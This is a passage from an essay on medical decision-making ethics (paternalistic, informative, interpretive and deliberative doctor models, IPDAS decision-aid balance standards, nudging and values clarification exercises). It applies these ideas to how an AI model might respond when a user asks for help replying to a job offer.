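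The check still partly works. A woman who has never thought about chemotherapy may still know that she can't miss six weeks of work, and can reject any account that ignores this. The doctor could also make it easier for her to disagree by telling her what the account is based on and offering a second one that fits equally well. "You may want as little treatment as possible right now, or you may want to do everything so that you don't have to think about it again" gives her two accounts to compare. The Emanuels' doctor offered only one, though he did suggest a second conversation.

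When a doctor gets this wrong, it is also hard to say whose values influenced the decision. In a study Quenum cites, psychiatrists and psychiatric nurses wrote crisis instructions for themselves, and 30% refused antipsychotic drugs and 46% refused electroconvulsive therapy, although some professionals worry that patients will use such documents to refuse treatment they need. So a clinician who steers a patient towards standard treatment may be passing on the profession's habits, and might not want that treatment personally.

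### GPT-4 plays all four doctors

Researchers have started to apply the four models to computers. *Control Search Rankings, Control the World* (2025) used them to examine what a good search engine would be. In *Which AI doctor would you like to see?*, Zohny, Allen and colleagues (2025) asked whether a language model could play each role. They were partly responding to ethicists' worry about "machine paternalism" in IBM's Watson for Oncology. That system ranked cancer treatments by how much they lengthened life rather than by quality of life, and did not encourage anyone to treat the ranking as a value judgement.

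Zohny and colleagues gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old, the Emanuels' breast cancer case and descriptions of the doctor's role, one description at a time. GPT-4 then wrote a conversation between a doctor and the patient. The researchers picked out passages that matched each description and concluded that GPT-4 could adapt to the different styles.

GPT-4 could imitate the tone of each role. Its paternalistic doctor is brisk and certain, and its informative one lists options. But the content is less faithful. GPT-4's paternalistic doctor tells the woman to have a mastectomy, whereas the Emanuels' paternalistic doctor told her to have a lumpectomy with radiation. Both claim to know her objective interests, yet they chose different operations, which is a good reason to distrust the paternalistic role.

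The prompt given to GPT-4 described a deliberative doctor as one who suggests why some values are worthier than others. In the published excerpts, GPT-4's deliberative doctor barely does this. The doctor asks which values "resonate" with the patient and recommends a lumpectomy to match them, as an interpretive doctor would.

The interpretive conversation is the most worrying, though it reads well. The patient says that she wants to keep working and to be there for her children. The doctor asks how she feels about "more aggressive treatments like chemotherapy", mentioning the side effects and the disruption to her daily life. She says the side effects worry her, and the doctor soon sums up that she would prefer to avoid chemotherapy if possible. She agrees. The doctor never mentions that a mother who wants to be there for her children might accept months of chemotherapy for a better chance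 of seeing them grow up. The patient's agreement doesn't confirm anything, because GPT-4 wrote her lines as well.

Zohny and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one case and no real patients. They mainly propose that patients should be able to choose the style they want and switch as their illness changes. They argue that patients' own autonomy gives them a reason to want that choice, but few doctors have the time or training to offer it.

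Zohny and colleagues also see a risk in letting patients choose a style. A confident patient may choose the informative style, and then nobody questions her false assumptions. A hesitant one may choose the paternalistic style and get used to deferring. At present patients take whichever doctor they get, and Zohny and colleagues suggest that this may protect some of them by exposing them to several styles. But they consider it unfair and think patients shouldn't have to adapt to their doctors. They built a chatbot instead that explains the advantages and drawbacks of each style.

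Someone who doesn't know what she wants may not know how she wants to decide either. Zohny and colleagues admit this and suggest that a language model could help her find out. But the model would then be interpreting how she wants to decide, and its description of the four styles can influence which one she picks.

### Help that becomes part of the decision

Wilkinson and Levy would also let patients choose a style, but for a different reason. They reject the idea that a decision is most truly a person's own when she makes it alone. A woman may be sure that she values equality but have only a vague idea of what it requires. She fills in the details by talking to people she trusts and watching what they do. If she relies on others to make her values precise, a decision she makes without their help will express her values less well. Wilkinson and Levy call this "scaffolded autonomy".

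In their version of the breast cancer consultation, the doctor explains the options and then pauses before discussing which might be best. The doctor asks whether the patient has found it helpful to talk through big decisions with anyone in the past. The doctor then says that different patients want different things from a doctor, and asks whether it would help her to have the facts, a decision made for her, a conversation about what matters most, or a recommendation. The doctor also asks whether she is worried about pressure from family or friends. She can go home and return the consent form another day.

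Support is hard to tell from interference. A patient's parents may help her think, or they may bully her. Wilkinson and Levy concede that a doctor would need to know each patient's life well to tell the difference, and seldom does. They suggest that helpful guidance should not count as an influence, since it is part of how the person thinks. That seems right for a couple who have made decisions together for thirty years. For anyone else, somebody still has to judge whether the guidance was helpful, and calling it part of the person's thinking doesn't make this easier.

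Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, argue that language models could provide this kind of support for medical consent. In their four-phase plan, a doctor first discusses the patient's goals and values with her. She then talks to a specially designed consent system at home, for as long as she likes. The system reports her questions and any apparent gaps in her understanding to the doctor, who discusses them with her before confirming her consent. The patient therefore has a doctor as well as the system, whereas the user with the job offer has only the assistant.

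Allen and colleagues warn that such a system could push patients towards a particular ordering of values, or go wrong by "resolving ambiguities prematurely". Its questions might imply a particular trade-off between length and quality of life. Asking a patient how many months of nausea she would accept for an extra year of life, for example, already frames her choice as a trade in months. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that even a short exchange with a language model temporarily shifted people's priorities towards their personal interests, although the model had been instructed not to promote any values.

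An unresolved ambiguity can be useful. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) takes an example from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen about American law schools. Before rankings became dominant, applicants worked out what they wanted from a legal education by reading about different schools and visiting them. Later applicants could look up which school was best without asking what "best" meant to them. This saved them a lot of time, but some of them lost the chance to form their own view.

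### Formative autonomy

Allen and colleagues describe the possible loss as one of "formative autonomy", a term they take from *Nudges and hard choices* (Raskoff, 2022), which builds on the work of the philosopher Ruth Chang. In *Hard Choices* (2017), Chang argues that two options can be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equally good. Lemon sorbet and apple pie, for example, are both delicious in different ways. If they were equally good, adding whipped cream to the pie would make it the better dessert. Often it doesn't, and Chang then calls the two "on a par".

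Careers can be on a par too. A person choosing between law and philosophy may have good reasons for each and find that a slightly higher salary in law doesn't settle it. Chang thinks this person can commit to one, for example by putting herself behind the intellectual excitement of philosophy, and so give herself a new reason to choose it. Or she can drift into law because it is the easiest path or will please her parents. Chang thinks many law students are drifters, but she considers both responses rational.

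Raskoff applies this idea to what other people may do to someone facing such a choice. She distinguishes decisional autonomy from formative autonomy. Decisional autonomy is choosing the option you most prefer from a reasonable range. Formative autonomy is settling how much weight your values have against each other, and so forming a preference. A doctor can leave a patient's decisional autonomy intact, by keeping every option open and applying no pressure, and still decide for her how to weigh her values.

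Raskoff's example is close to the job offer. A student who can't decide between medicine and philosophy sees her academic adviser. He has already registered her for the pre-medical courses and gives her pamphlets about medical schools. When she says she is also serious about philosophy, he tells her it's her choice and she can cancel. She may drift into medicine and come to like it. Raskoff thinks the infringement is arguably worse if she likes it, because the adviser has then given her a preference as well as a career. A finished acceptance letter could have the same effect on a user who hadn't decided about the job.

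Some defenders of such nudges say that they do little harm because they work only on people without strong preferences. Raskoff replies that nudging these people is more of a concern, because they have yet to settle what they prefer. She doesn't object to every nudge. A restaurant that puts porridge ahead of pancakes may settle a hard choice for its customers, but the choice doesn't matter much. Even in important cases, other considerations can outweigh formative autonomy.

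Allen and colleagues combine this idea with scaffolding, though the two don't fit together perfectly. Wilkinson and Levy want other people to help make a person's values precise, and think that some nudges might count as support. Raskoff wants the person to settle her values herself. All three could probably agree on a helper who sets out several ways of weighing the options, asks the patient to explain her reasoning and leaves the weighing to her. Allen and colleagues suggest something like this, and ways to measure whether it works.

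### Four replies to the job offer

The user with the job offer wrote only "help me reply to this". Each model would produce a different reply.

A paternalistic assistant writes the acceptance and says, "Here's your reply. It's a good offer and you don't want to lose it, so I'd send this today." The assistant in the original example also wrote the acceptance, but gave no reason.

An informative assistant might write, "You could accept, negotiate, ask for more time or decline. Many employers expect some negotiation, and asking for a few days is normal. I'll draft whichever reply you choose."

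The interpretive assistant has only five words and a job offer to interpret. It could write, "It sounds as though you're pleased about this but not quite sure about the money. Shall I ask for a bit more?" That would fit almost anyone with a job offer, and she might well say yes.

A deliberative assistant would argue with her: "I think you should negotiate. An awkward email is over in a day, and you'll live with this salary for years. It's worth learning to ask." A good friend might say that too, but would know whether she has savings and how she took the last rejection. A doctor who argues for health can draw on the profession's long experience of what illness does to people. A general-purpose assistant may know a lot about salaries, but it has no comparable standing to tell her that money should matter more to her than security.

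An assistant that barely knows the user should start with the informative reply. The Emanuels thought the informative model could be justified when doctor and patient meet only once, as in a walk-in clinic, because they have no continuing relationship in which to work out the patient's values. An assistant answering a stranger's first message is in much the same position. The Emanuels' argument against the informative doctor still applies, since the user may read the four options and have no idea which she wants, but the assistant can do more than give her the facts. If she replies that she can't decide, she will probably say something about why, and the assistant can then offer an interpretation as a guess, preferably alongside a second one. It can argue for an option if she asks what it thinks.

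A long record of a user's earlier conversations could give an assistant only a slightly better starting point for understanding her values. Ben-Moshe discusses a well-known case in which a doctor, Timothy Quill, had treated a woman called Diane for several years before she developed leukaemia. She had a 25% chance of survival and refused treatment. Quill had watched her overcome alcoholism and depression, so he expected her to change her mind and fight the disease. She didn't, and over several meetings he gradually came to understand the decision from her point of view. An assistant with years of a user's messages could easily make a similar wrong guess, and it would need to let the user explain why it was wrong.

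## Presenting options in a balanced way

The informative reply to the job offer listed four options, then added that many employers expect some negotiation and that asking for a few days is normal. Both remarks are fair, but they reassure the user about two of the options, and the reply included nothing similar about accepting or declining. That alone may make her lean towards negotiating. Writers of patient decision aids have worried about sentences like these for more than twenty years and now have a long checklist for catching them.

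### From an aim to a checklist

By 2003, patients who learned about alternatives to surgery were having fewer hysterectomies and fewer operations for slipped discs, just as prostate surgery had dropped in Denver and Seattle. Researchers thought this was good as long as the decision aid was unbiased, as Stacey and Volk recount in *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration* (2021), but nothing stopped anyone from producing a biased one.

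That year a group of volunteers founded the IPDAS Collaboration to set standards for decision aids. More than 100 people from 14 countries rated possible criteria, and 74 items made it onto the original checklist. The checklist left out patients' personal stories because the evidence about them conflicted. Applying all 74 items proved to be a lot of work, so the collaboration later asked 127 people whether an aid that omitted each item or handled it badly would risk harmful bias. Their answers helped separate the items an aid must have from those that would only improve it.

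IPDAS 5.0, which Volk and colleagues published in the BMJ in June 2026, keeps that separation. The 202 participants came from 26 countries and included patients, policy-makers, researchers and clinicians who do research. They voted in two rounds, and a change needed 66% agreement within each of four groups of voters (Stacey, Volk and colleagues, 2025, *International Patient Decision Aid Standards Update (IPDAS 5.0)*), so the researchers could not outvote the patients.

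| Type of criterion | Number | Purpose | Examples that concern balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifying | 7 | To decide whether something counts as a decision aid at all | Lists the options, including "wait and see" where relevant; describes the benefits and harms of the options |
| Essential | 10, of which 3 apply only to screening | To reduce the risk of a biased decision | Shows the good and bad features of the options in a balanced manner |
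| Enhancing | 54 | To improve the aid further | Allows side-by-side comparison; gives both survival and death rates; uses common denominators; reports that undecided patients found it balanced |

Other criteria cover values, funding and the quality of the evidence.

Some of the items on balance are easy to check. If an aid for early prostate cancer compares only surgery and radiation, a reader can't learn from it that he could have neither for now. A table with one column per option makes it easy to see if the drawbacks of surgery are missing. Giving both frames means printing the survival rate and the death rate together, whereas each of McNeil's respondents read only one of them.

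Risks are easier to compare when they share a denominator. A risk of 1 in 25 is higher than a risk of 1 in 40, but a hurried reader may notice only that 40 is bigger than 25. Writing them as 40 in 1,000 and 25 in 1,000 makes it clear which is higher. The risks should also cover the same period, since a five-year risk looks reassuringly small next to a lifetime one.

The test uses undecided patients because people who have made up their minds are less useful judges of balance. Someone who already wants surgery may think a fair account is slanted against it.

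Oddly, IPDAS 5.0 makes the general requirement for balance essential, while concrete rules, such as giving both frames, are only enhancing. An aid that quotes only survival rates therefore breaks no specific rule that it was required to follow. The essential criterion defines "balanced" with similar words (neutral, unbiased, non-directive, complete), so somebody still has to judge whether an aid meets it. In *Appraising the Quality of Patient Decision Aids for Brain and Heart Health*, Lewis, Goge and colleagues (2026) had two reviewers score each of 51 aids on the seven essential criteria that apply to every aid, counting anything unclear as a failure. The average score was 5.8.

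The participants also approved downgrading one item from essential to enhancing. That item covers describing the uncertainty around a probability, with a range or a phrase like "our best guess is". Stacey and colleagues don't give a reason for the change. Leaving out uncertainty can make an aid less balanced, though one could argue that uncertainty has more to do with accuracy, since admitting it doesn't obviously favour any option. Suppose doctors have studied one treatment for forty years and another for three. If the aid gives a single figure for each, the newer treatment looks as well understood as the old one, which favours the newer treatment.

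Even so, developers can use the list. The second version of *Posttraumatic Stress Disorder Treatment Decision Aid* was nearly finished when the new criteria came out in March 2025, and it needed only a few last edits to meet every qualifying and essential criterion.

### Measuring balance

For years the standards required balance without defining it. The collaboration's original background document implied only that a balanced aid does not inadvertently persuade anyone, and did not say how to achieve this. In *Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids*, Abhyankar, Volk and colleagues (2013) reviewed 40 articles and combined the definitions of balance they found in 12 of them. They defined an aid as balanced if it presents the relevant options and the information about them completely and without bias, in both content and format, so that people can process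 the information without bias.

*Providing Balanced Information about Options in Patient Decision Aids* (Martin, Andersen and colleagues, 2021) updated that review with 64 articles, 13 of which offered definitions. Its longer definition adds that information should be objective, salient, transparent and grounded in evidence, should cover the illness as well as the options, and should not favour one option over another. This is more demanding, but it still includes the word "unbiased" without explaining how a developer can tell whether a leaflet is biased.

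Balance is measured less well than it is defined. Of the 64 articles, 42 quantified balance, but only 8 tested the mechanisms that may introduce bias. Studies in the earlier review usually asked people who had used the aid whether it was balanced. Abhyankar and colleagues found ten studies that asked at least ten people, always on a five-point scale, and the share who called the aid completely balanced ranged from 16% to 96%. That share was at least 70% for all six aids that showed the options side by side, and at most 57% for the other four.

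That gap is striking for such a simple layout change. But the ten aids covered different decisions, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether two of the low-scoring aids had a side-by-side display. Abhyankar and colleagues also warn that the arguments in a neat table can be as lopsided as arguments anywhere else. People may be rating the neatness of the table rather than the balance of its arguments.

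Griffith, Fichter and colleagues (2008), in *Should a colon cancer screening decision aid include the option of no testing?*, showed 106 people one of two versions of a 35-minute video about colon cancer screening. The longer version had under two minutes of extra material, in which a doctor said he had chosen screening for peace of mind and a health researcher said he had decided against it because cutting a very small risk wasn't worth the trouble to him. Only 16% of viewers called the version they saw balanced, and most thought it favoured screening. The extra material made the video seem slightly less one-sided, scoring 1.8 against 1.6 on a scale where 1 meant strongly in favour of screening and 3 meant neither for nor against, but it also made the video less clear, and viewers liked it less.

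A score of 16% may not be bad here. Screening for colon cancer works, and US authorities recommend it for people aged 50 to 75. Viewers who said the video favoured screening may have been describing the evidence accurately. A slanted account and a fair account of one-sided facts could both get this rating.

Asking readers whether a decision aid is balanced can miss a hidden slant. The people in McNeil's experiment who read only survival rates had no reason to call the page unbalanced, because everything on it was true and they never saw the version with mortality rates. Martin and colleagues recommend experiments that test new features of an aid for bias, along with objective checks of what patients and experts believe.

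### The case against neutrality

Some option has to come first on the page, and every probability has to be worded somehow. A nudge uses order or wording to change people's choices in a predictable direction without taking any option away, according to an abstract for the Australasian Association of Bioethics and Health Law (2025) conference. Abhyankar and colleagues concede that information must be framed one way or another, and that research on decisions shows how hard it is to avoid influencing people. If so, a developer who declines to pick a direction still influences the patient, perhaps towards the option that is worse for her, and nobody has checked whether it is. It seems better to choose the order that helps her.

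Clinicians who try to present options neutrally can still seem to recommend one. *Balancing obligations* (Xafis, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2014) cites a study of counselling about whether to resuscitate extremely premature babies. About 68% of the mothers thought the counsellor had recommended a course of action, but only 27% of the counsellors thought they had.

Patients and their doctors also don't start out neutral. In *Decision Aids*, Blumenthal-Barby, Cantor and colleagues (2013) argued that balance should therefore not always be the goal, and that a nudge is sometimes more ethical. Robert Volk, one of the five authors, now co-leads the IPDAS Collaboration, so the criticism came from within the field. Baylor College of Medicine's *'Nudge' can be ethical choice* describes the three situations they had in mind.

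- **Early prostate cancer.** For some men, monitoring the cancer is a reasonable alternative to treating it at once, but many doctors don't bring it up or pass over it quickly. The aid could be designed to make patients think about it more.
- **Colon cancer screening.** Guidelines recommend it. The aid could compare four kinds of test and leave out the option of having none.
- **Blood clots in the leg.** Warfarin tablets mean avoiding some foods and having frequent blood tests. Heparin means injecting yourself once or twice a day. For most patients they work equally well, so the aid could ask the patient what matters to her and then encourage the treatment that fits.

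Xafis and colleagues reached a similar view while writing a handbook for parents deciding whether to keep a dying child on life support. They noticed that they had given more space to stopping treatment than to continuing it. They decided this was right because hospitals exist to preserve life, most parents instinctively want everything done, and parents don't need a booklet to help them continue treatment. In interviews, parents who felt that staff had left them to decide alone later struggled with whether they had done the right thing.

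They distinguish neutrality, which gives every option equal weight, from what they call balance, which gives each option the weight that evidence and ethics justify. IPDAS uses "balanced" to mean something much closer to neutral. Equal airtime is right for parties in an election but would be absurd for astronomers and astrologers in a programme about the planets.

Doctors and the public seem fairly comfortable with nudging. In *Perspectives on using decision-making nudges in physician-patient communications*, 89 junior doctors and 336 people recruited online judged imaginary conversations in which a patient with advanced cancer chose between chemotherapy and hospice care. Both groups thought better of the doctor who nudged. But they were judging someone else's consultation, and people might feel differently if they learned that a doctor had nudged them.

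### Removing the biases one knows about

Every way of presenting options influences the choice, but some ways are more biased than others. Researchers can find and remove particular biases from a decision aid, which makes it better even if it can't be perfectly neutral.

In *Testing whether decision aids introduce cognitive biases*, Ubel, Smith and colleagues (2010) gave 663 women at high risk of breast cancer different versions of a decision aid about tamoxifen, a drug that can prevent the disease. Women thought better of the drug if they read about its risks before its benefits than if they read about its benefits first. The order made no difference among women who also got information about the other health risks they faced. The aid's developers could therefore avoid this particular bias by including that information, instead of having to choose which way to push people.

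The direction of the effect also makes order hard to use as a nudge. Someone who wanted more women to consider tamoxifen might well have put the benefits first, which would have made the drug less attractive. Choosing the helpful order requires knowing what each order does, and researchers who have learned that may also have learned how to cancel the effect.

The prostate example is a weaker case for promoting monitoring than it first seems. If men don't hear about monitoring, they need to be told about it, and any aid that lists the options properly already does that. An aid that goes further and promotes monitoring also reaches men whose doctors explained it well or even preferred it. Abhyankar and colleagues, who included Blumenthal-Barby and Volk, suggest that an aid could correct a common misconception in a separate section and leave the main comparison unchanged. They admit that nobody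 has established whether balance alone can undo a bias patients already have.

On colon cancer, the same review suggests using a different name, such as "health promotion tool", for material that aims to increase screening. This is partly a matter of labels, but an honest label tells readers what kind of material they are reading. The disagreement may also matter less than either side assumes, since hearing a researcher argue against screening did not noticeably reduce people's interest in it in Griffith's study. That study was small and did not assign people at random, and nearly three-quarters of them were already up to date with their screening, so a larger trial among unscreened people could still find a difference.

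The blood clot example hardly departs from balance at all, since the two treatments start level and the patient's own answers decide between them.

Life support is the hardest case for a defender of neutrality, and the handbook's approach seems defensible because of its conditions. Xafis and colleagues want written material to supplement a conversation with professionals, acknowledge every option that could be appropriate, and state openly which options it emphasises and why. They also want families and clinicians to review it. Critics object that nudges bypass a person's reasoning, but openness answers much of that objection because a reader who knows about the emphasis can argue with it. Xafis and colleagues add that a slanted booklet is unlikely to lead to a child's death by mistake, because the doctors would have to agree to stop treatment. The user with the job offer has no such protection,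 because if a slanted reply persuades her to accept, she can do so without anyone else's agreement.

### Applying the criteria to one reply

Some of these criteria carry over to the job offer easily, and others need things that an assistant doesn't have.

| Criterion | In a reply to "help me reply to this" |
|---|---|
| States the decision | Easy: "You haven't said whether you want to take the job." |
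| Includes "wait and see" | Easy: ask the employer for a few days |
| Gives benefits and harms, side by side | Possible in general terms, with one of each for every option |
| Uses both frames, common denominators and matching periods | Only if comparable figures exist |
| Describes uncertainty | Possible, and usually necessary |
| Undecided readers found it balanced | Impossible to show for a reply that nobody has read before |

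A reply that met the first three might read: "You haven't said whether you want the job. Accepting now secures it, but probably settles the salary. Asking for more could raise the salary, though the employer may refuse and, less likely, withdraw the offer. Asking for a few days gives you time to think, but may make you look less keen. Declining leaves you free to look elsewhere, without this job to fall back on." This reply is a bit dull, and a reader couldn't tell from it what the assistant would do. It is also fairer than the informative reply and only a few lines longer.

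An assistant that tries too hard to follow the rules about numbers could do real harm. How often employers withdraw an offer because a candidate asks for more money depends on the country, the trade and the employer. An assistant could write that 5 offers in 100 are withdrawn and 95 are not, which would satisfy the rule about frames but be meaningless if it had made up the 5. One doctor interviewed for *Critical Care Physicians' Perspectives on Nudging in Communication* thought that "quoting made-up statistics is always inappropriate", even when the doctor believes them. Much of what an assistant tells people about jobs, flats or family quarrels has no trial behind it, so describing uncertainty ought to be essential for assistants, whatever its rank in IPDAS 5.0.

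A decision aid is a fixed text, so a developer can test it on undecided patients and then give the same words to thousands of people. An assistant writes each reply afresh, so its developer would have to test how it tends to present options, by collecting hundreds of its replies to half-formed requests and showing them to people who are undecided. Because ratings are not very informative, it would be better to vary the order of the options, as Ubel and colleagues did, and see whether people's preferences change with it.

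Even-handedness also has limits. Suppose the job offer asks the user to pay a £400 "training deposit" before her first day. A balanced list of the advantages and disadvantages of accepting would not help her, because she needs to hear that the offer looks like a fraud.

### Where the list of options comes from

All these criteria depend on somebody knowing what the options are. In medicine, developers of a decision aid can usually get them from trials, guidelines and specialists before any patient uses it.

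Even approved patient decision aids can leave out options. Gheondea-Eladi (2019), in *Patient decision aids*, randomly selected 20 aids from an approved inventory and mapped each as a decision tree, a diagram in which every choice leads to further branches. Twelve of the aids never discussed some of the branches. Many offered two options when more were available, and "do not take" could cover several different courses of action. It is much easier to check that an aid describes each listed option fairly than to notice a missing one.

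An assistant has to write the list of options itself, on the spot, for a situation it knows only from a letter the user pasted. Besides the four obvious replies, she could accept on condition that she works from home on Fridays, show the offer to her present employer, or telephone instead of writing. Nobody could list every option, and she wouldn't want an assistant to try. So "complete", which appears in both definitions of balance, can't mean the same thing for an assistant as it does for a choice between two operations.

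An assistant could aim for the more modest standard of offering at least one option from each main branch of a decision tree, and mentioning that there may be others. The user has to decide whether to answer now, whether she wants the job, and whether she wants it on these terms. Depending on her answers, she can ask for more time, decline, negotiate or accept. Asking to work from home on Fridays falls under negotiating. By this standard, an assistant that drafts a formal, a friendly and a brief acceptance letter has offered very little, because all three are on the same branch, although the user may feel that she has had a choice.

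The weakness is that the assistant also chooses the tree's branches. If it starts from the question "How much more should she ask for?", it will leave out declining and waiting, however carefully it covers the remaining branches. Developers could have careers advisers draw the trees for common cases, much as specialists help to write decision aids. An unusual request won't have a tree prepared for it, and the user may be the only person who can notice what is missing, so it would help for the assistant to ask her.

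### When one draft is better than the others

Suppose the assistant skips the summary and writes all four letters. The acceptance will probably be the best, since the offer contains everything needed to write it. The user hasn't given a figure or a reason for the letter asking for more money, so that letter will have a blank or a vague sentence about "market rates". She still has the same reason to send the acceptance, which is that it is ready.

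Offering four drafts does not make the options balanced if the acceptance is the best letter. Abhyankar and colleagues apply balance to the format of information as well as its content, and polish is part of a letter's format. Shuffling the drafts would even out the effect of order over thousands of users, but each user would still see only one order, and the acceptance would still be the best letter wherever it appeared.

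The assistant also shouldn't write a worse acceptance on purpose, because the user may want the job and deserves a good letter if she does. It should look at why the negotiation draft is weaker. Negotiating is more trouble than accepting, since she will have to wait for an answer and may have an uncomfortable phone call, and a balanced reply mentions that drawback. The blank where the salary should go is not a drawback of negotiating, only unfinished work. The assistant can ask what she earns now and what similar jobs pay, and help her choose a figure.

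In most cases it would be simpler for the assistant to describe each possible reply in a sentence of about the same length, then write only the one she picks. The descriptions could still be slanted, but a slant is easier to see in four sentences than in four letters. She would have to send one more message, which is not much to ask when the subject is her job. If she asks for all four drafts anyway, the assistant can at least tell her that the negotiating letter is rougher because it lacks a figure, so that she doesn't take that as a reason to accept.

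## Helping people work out what matters to them

A patient can read a complete and fair account of her options and still not know which one she wants. The user with the job offer could be just as stuck after reading four even-handed descriptions of possible replies. Many patient decision aids include an exercise, called a values clarification method, to help patients work out what matters to them.

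In *Clarifying Values*, Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021) distinguish implicit from explicit methods. A decision aid that uses an implicit method describes the options in enough detail for the patient to imagine living with them, or simply encourages her to think about what she cares about. An explicit method gives her something to do, such as filling in a worksheet, moving a slider or having a structured conversation. "Values" here means anything that matters to her for this decision, from her religion to her work schedule.

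### What the exercises ask people to do

A hypothetical patient has failing kidneys and will need a dialysis machine to clean her blood several times a week, either at home or in hospital. At home she could choose her hours, but her husband would have to help and the supplies would fill the spare room. In hospital, nurses would run the machine at fixed times.

| Method | What the patient does | With the dialysis patient |
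|---|---|---|
| Open reflection | Talks or writes about what matters, with few prompts | "What would you hate to give up?" |
| Rating scales | Marks how important each feature is | "How important is free time, from 0 to 10?" |
| Pros and cons | Lists or ticks advantages and drawbacks, and marks the ones that matter | She ticks "a nurse is there if something goes wrong" |
| Trade-off tasks | Decides how much of one thing she would give up for another | "Would you still choose home if it saved you only two hours a week?" |
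| Methods that show the fit | Rates the features, and a formula works out which option suits her ratings | "Your answers favour home dialysis" |

Open reflection lets a patient raise something the designers never thought of, such as enjoying the company of other patients, and it can work well. Witteman and colleagues include a 2002 trial by Kennedy and colleagues of 894 women choosing a treatment for heavy periods. Women who talked through what mattered to them had fewer of the more invasive operations, while information alone made no difference to treatment. But in a 2018 trial by Epstein and colleagues, similar conversations with people who had advanced cancer increased their distress as well as improving communication.

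Rating scales are quick, but patients can give everything a 10. The family-practice patients who rated both long life and comfort at 10 told researchers very little about which they would give up. A list of pros and cons can make six small drawbacks seem more important than one large one because they take up more of the page.

Trade-off tasks make patients weigh the features of their options against each other. In point allocation, the patient divides 100 points among the features, so giving more to free time leaves fewer for the rest. The threshold technique changes one feature step by step until she switches to the other option. In a time trade-off, she says how many years of healthy life she would give up to avoid living in a particular state of health. That is a hard question for someone who has just learned that her kidneys are failing.

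Saying that free time matters more to her than security also means little until she knows how much of each is at stake. If home dialysis would save her twelve hours a week, free time could reasonably decide the matter, but if it would save her one hour, it probably shouldn't. A method called swing weighting accounts for this by asking her to compare the full change from worst to best on each feature.

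### A worked example: home or hospital dialysis

Methods that show how well each option fits usually rely on multicriteria decision analysis. The patient scores each option on each feature and gives every feature a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The formula multiplies each score by the feature's weight and adds up the results for each option. Suppose the dialysis patient does this on Monday and again on Thursday, giving the same scores but slightly different weights. Higher scores are always better, so the 3 for household burden means that home dialysis would be hard on her family.

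| Feature | Home | Hospital | Monday's weight | Thursday's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free time | 8 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Security | 4 | 8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Household burden | 3 | 8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

On Monday, home dialysis wins by 5.8 to 5.5:

- Home: (0.5 × 8) + (0.3 × 4) + (0.2 × 3) = 5.8
- Hospital: (0.5 × 3) + (0.3 × 8) + (0.2 × 8) = 5.5

On Thursday, hospital dialysis wins by 6.0 to 5.4:

- Home: (0.4 × 8) + (0.4 × 4) + (0.2 × 3) = 5.4
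- Hospital: (0.4 × 3) + (0.4 × 8) + (0.2 × 8) = 6.0

If the weight on household burden stays at 0.2, the two options tie when the weight on free time is about 0.47. Monday's result would therefore have changed if she had weighted free time at 0.46 instead of 0.5, and few people could tell those weights apart by introspection.

If she already had a settled view of how free time compares with security, at least one set of weights misstates it, and more thought should help her correct the weights. But she may have had no such view before Monday, since people often form preferences while answering questions about them. In that case neither set is a mistake, because she chose 0.5 only when the exercise required a number, and the formula then used it to recommend how she should spend the next several years.

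The choice of exercise can also affect how much weight people say they give each feature. Witteman and colleagues include a 2013 trial by Pignone and colleagues on prostate cancer screening in men aged 50 to 70. Slightly fewer men named the chance of dying as the most important feature after a task that asked them to choose repeatedly between made-up screening tests. A rating and ranking exercise made it more important to them. Neither exercise changed how many men intended to have the screening.

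The dialysis calculation is still useful. It can help the patient see that her choice depends largely on how much she values free time compared with security, and that she is close to the point where it could go either way. She could then spend an afternoon with someone who runs a machine at home, which would teach her more about how secure she would feel than a third attempt at the weights. If she is disappointed when home dialysis scores highest, she has probably left something out of the calculation. But a program that prints only "home dialysis, 5.8" gives her no reason to make that visit or examine her reaction.

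### What the trials found

Witteman and colleagues found 33 articles reporting randomised trials of 43 explicit methods for helping people work out what matters to them. They combined 11 trials that counted how many people made choices conflicting with their own stated values. Explicit methods reduced that number by about 4 in every 100 people (95% confidence interval 2 to 6). Twenty-nine trials measured decisional conflict, meaning how uncertain, uninformed, unsupported or unclear about their values people feel. In the 14 with complete enough data to combine, explicit methods reduced it by 0.2 of a standard deviation, which is usually considered a small effect.

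People made somewhat more consistent choices with multicriteria decision analysis than with the other methods. Witteman and colleagues suggest that developers consider it, but they also point out a possible circularity. The program shows the patient which option matches her ratings, and the researchers then check whether her choice matches those ratings. A patient who made up her ratings on the spot and then followed the program's advice would count as a success.

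The evidence has other weaknesses. In 18 of the 43 trials, people made an imaginary decision, often about a cancer they did not have, and the main results depend heavily on these studies. Results for decisional conflict varied widely between trials. Not every trial tested what people knew, so some of the choices that matched people's values may have matched badly informed values.

Van Til, Peay and colleagues (2026) were more cautious in *A Systematic Review of Quantitative Health Preference Methods to Support Value Clarification*, written for ISPOR, a professional society for health economics and outcomes research. They covered only methods that produce numbers. Their search, which ended in April 2023, found 50 studies, of which 28 only described how an exercise was designed or received, and only 10 involved patients who were facing the decision at the time. Seven studies compared decisional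 conflict with a control group. Van Til and colleagues count three in which the exercise reduced it, but elsewhere in the review they report that one of those three, about knee replacement, found no difference.

They concluded that nobody has shown any one method to be best. They also disagreed with Witteman and colleagues about the value of showing people how well each option fits, because they could not conclude that more personalised results bring choices closer to people's preferences. Some tools in their review present the result with phrases like "your best match is…", which sounds more certain than the dialysis example would justify.

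The two reviews disagree less than they seem to. Counting how many trials found a significant effect is a poor way to detect a small benefit, because a small trial can easily miss it. Witteman and colleagues pooled the trials they reviewed and found a small benefit. It seems reasonable to believe that explicit exercises help a little on average, but to have no firm view about which one to use.

### Why IPDAS 5.0 does not require an exercise

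Witteman and colleagues concluded that decision aids should include an explicit method for helping patients work out what matters to them, and Holly Witteman sat on the steering committee for IPDAS 5.0. Yet under the new standards, including such a method is only an enhancing criterion. To qualify as a decision aid, a leaflet needs only a question about which good and bad features matter most to patients, which could be a single sentence, or a description of what it is like to live with the consequences.

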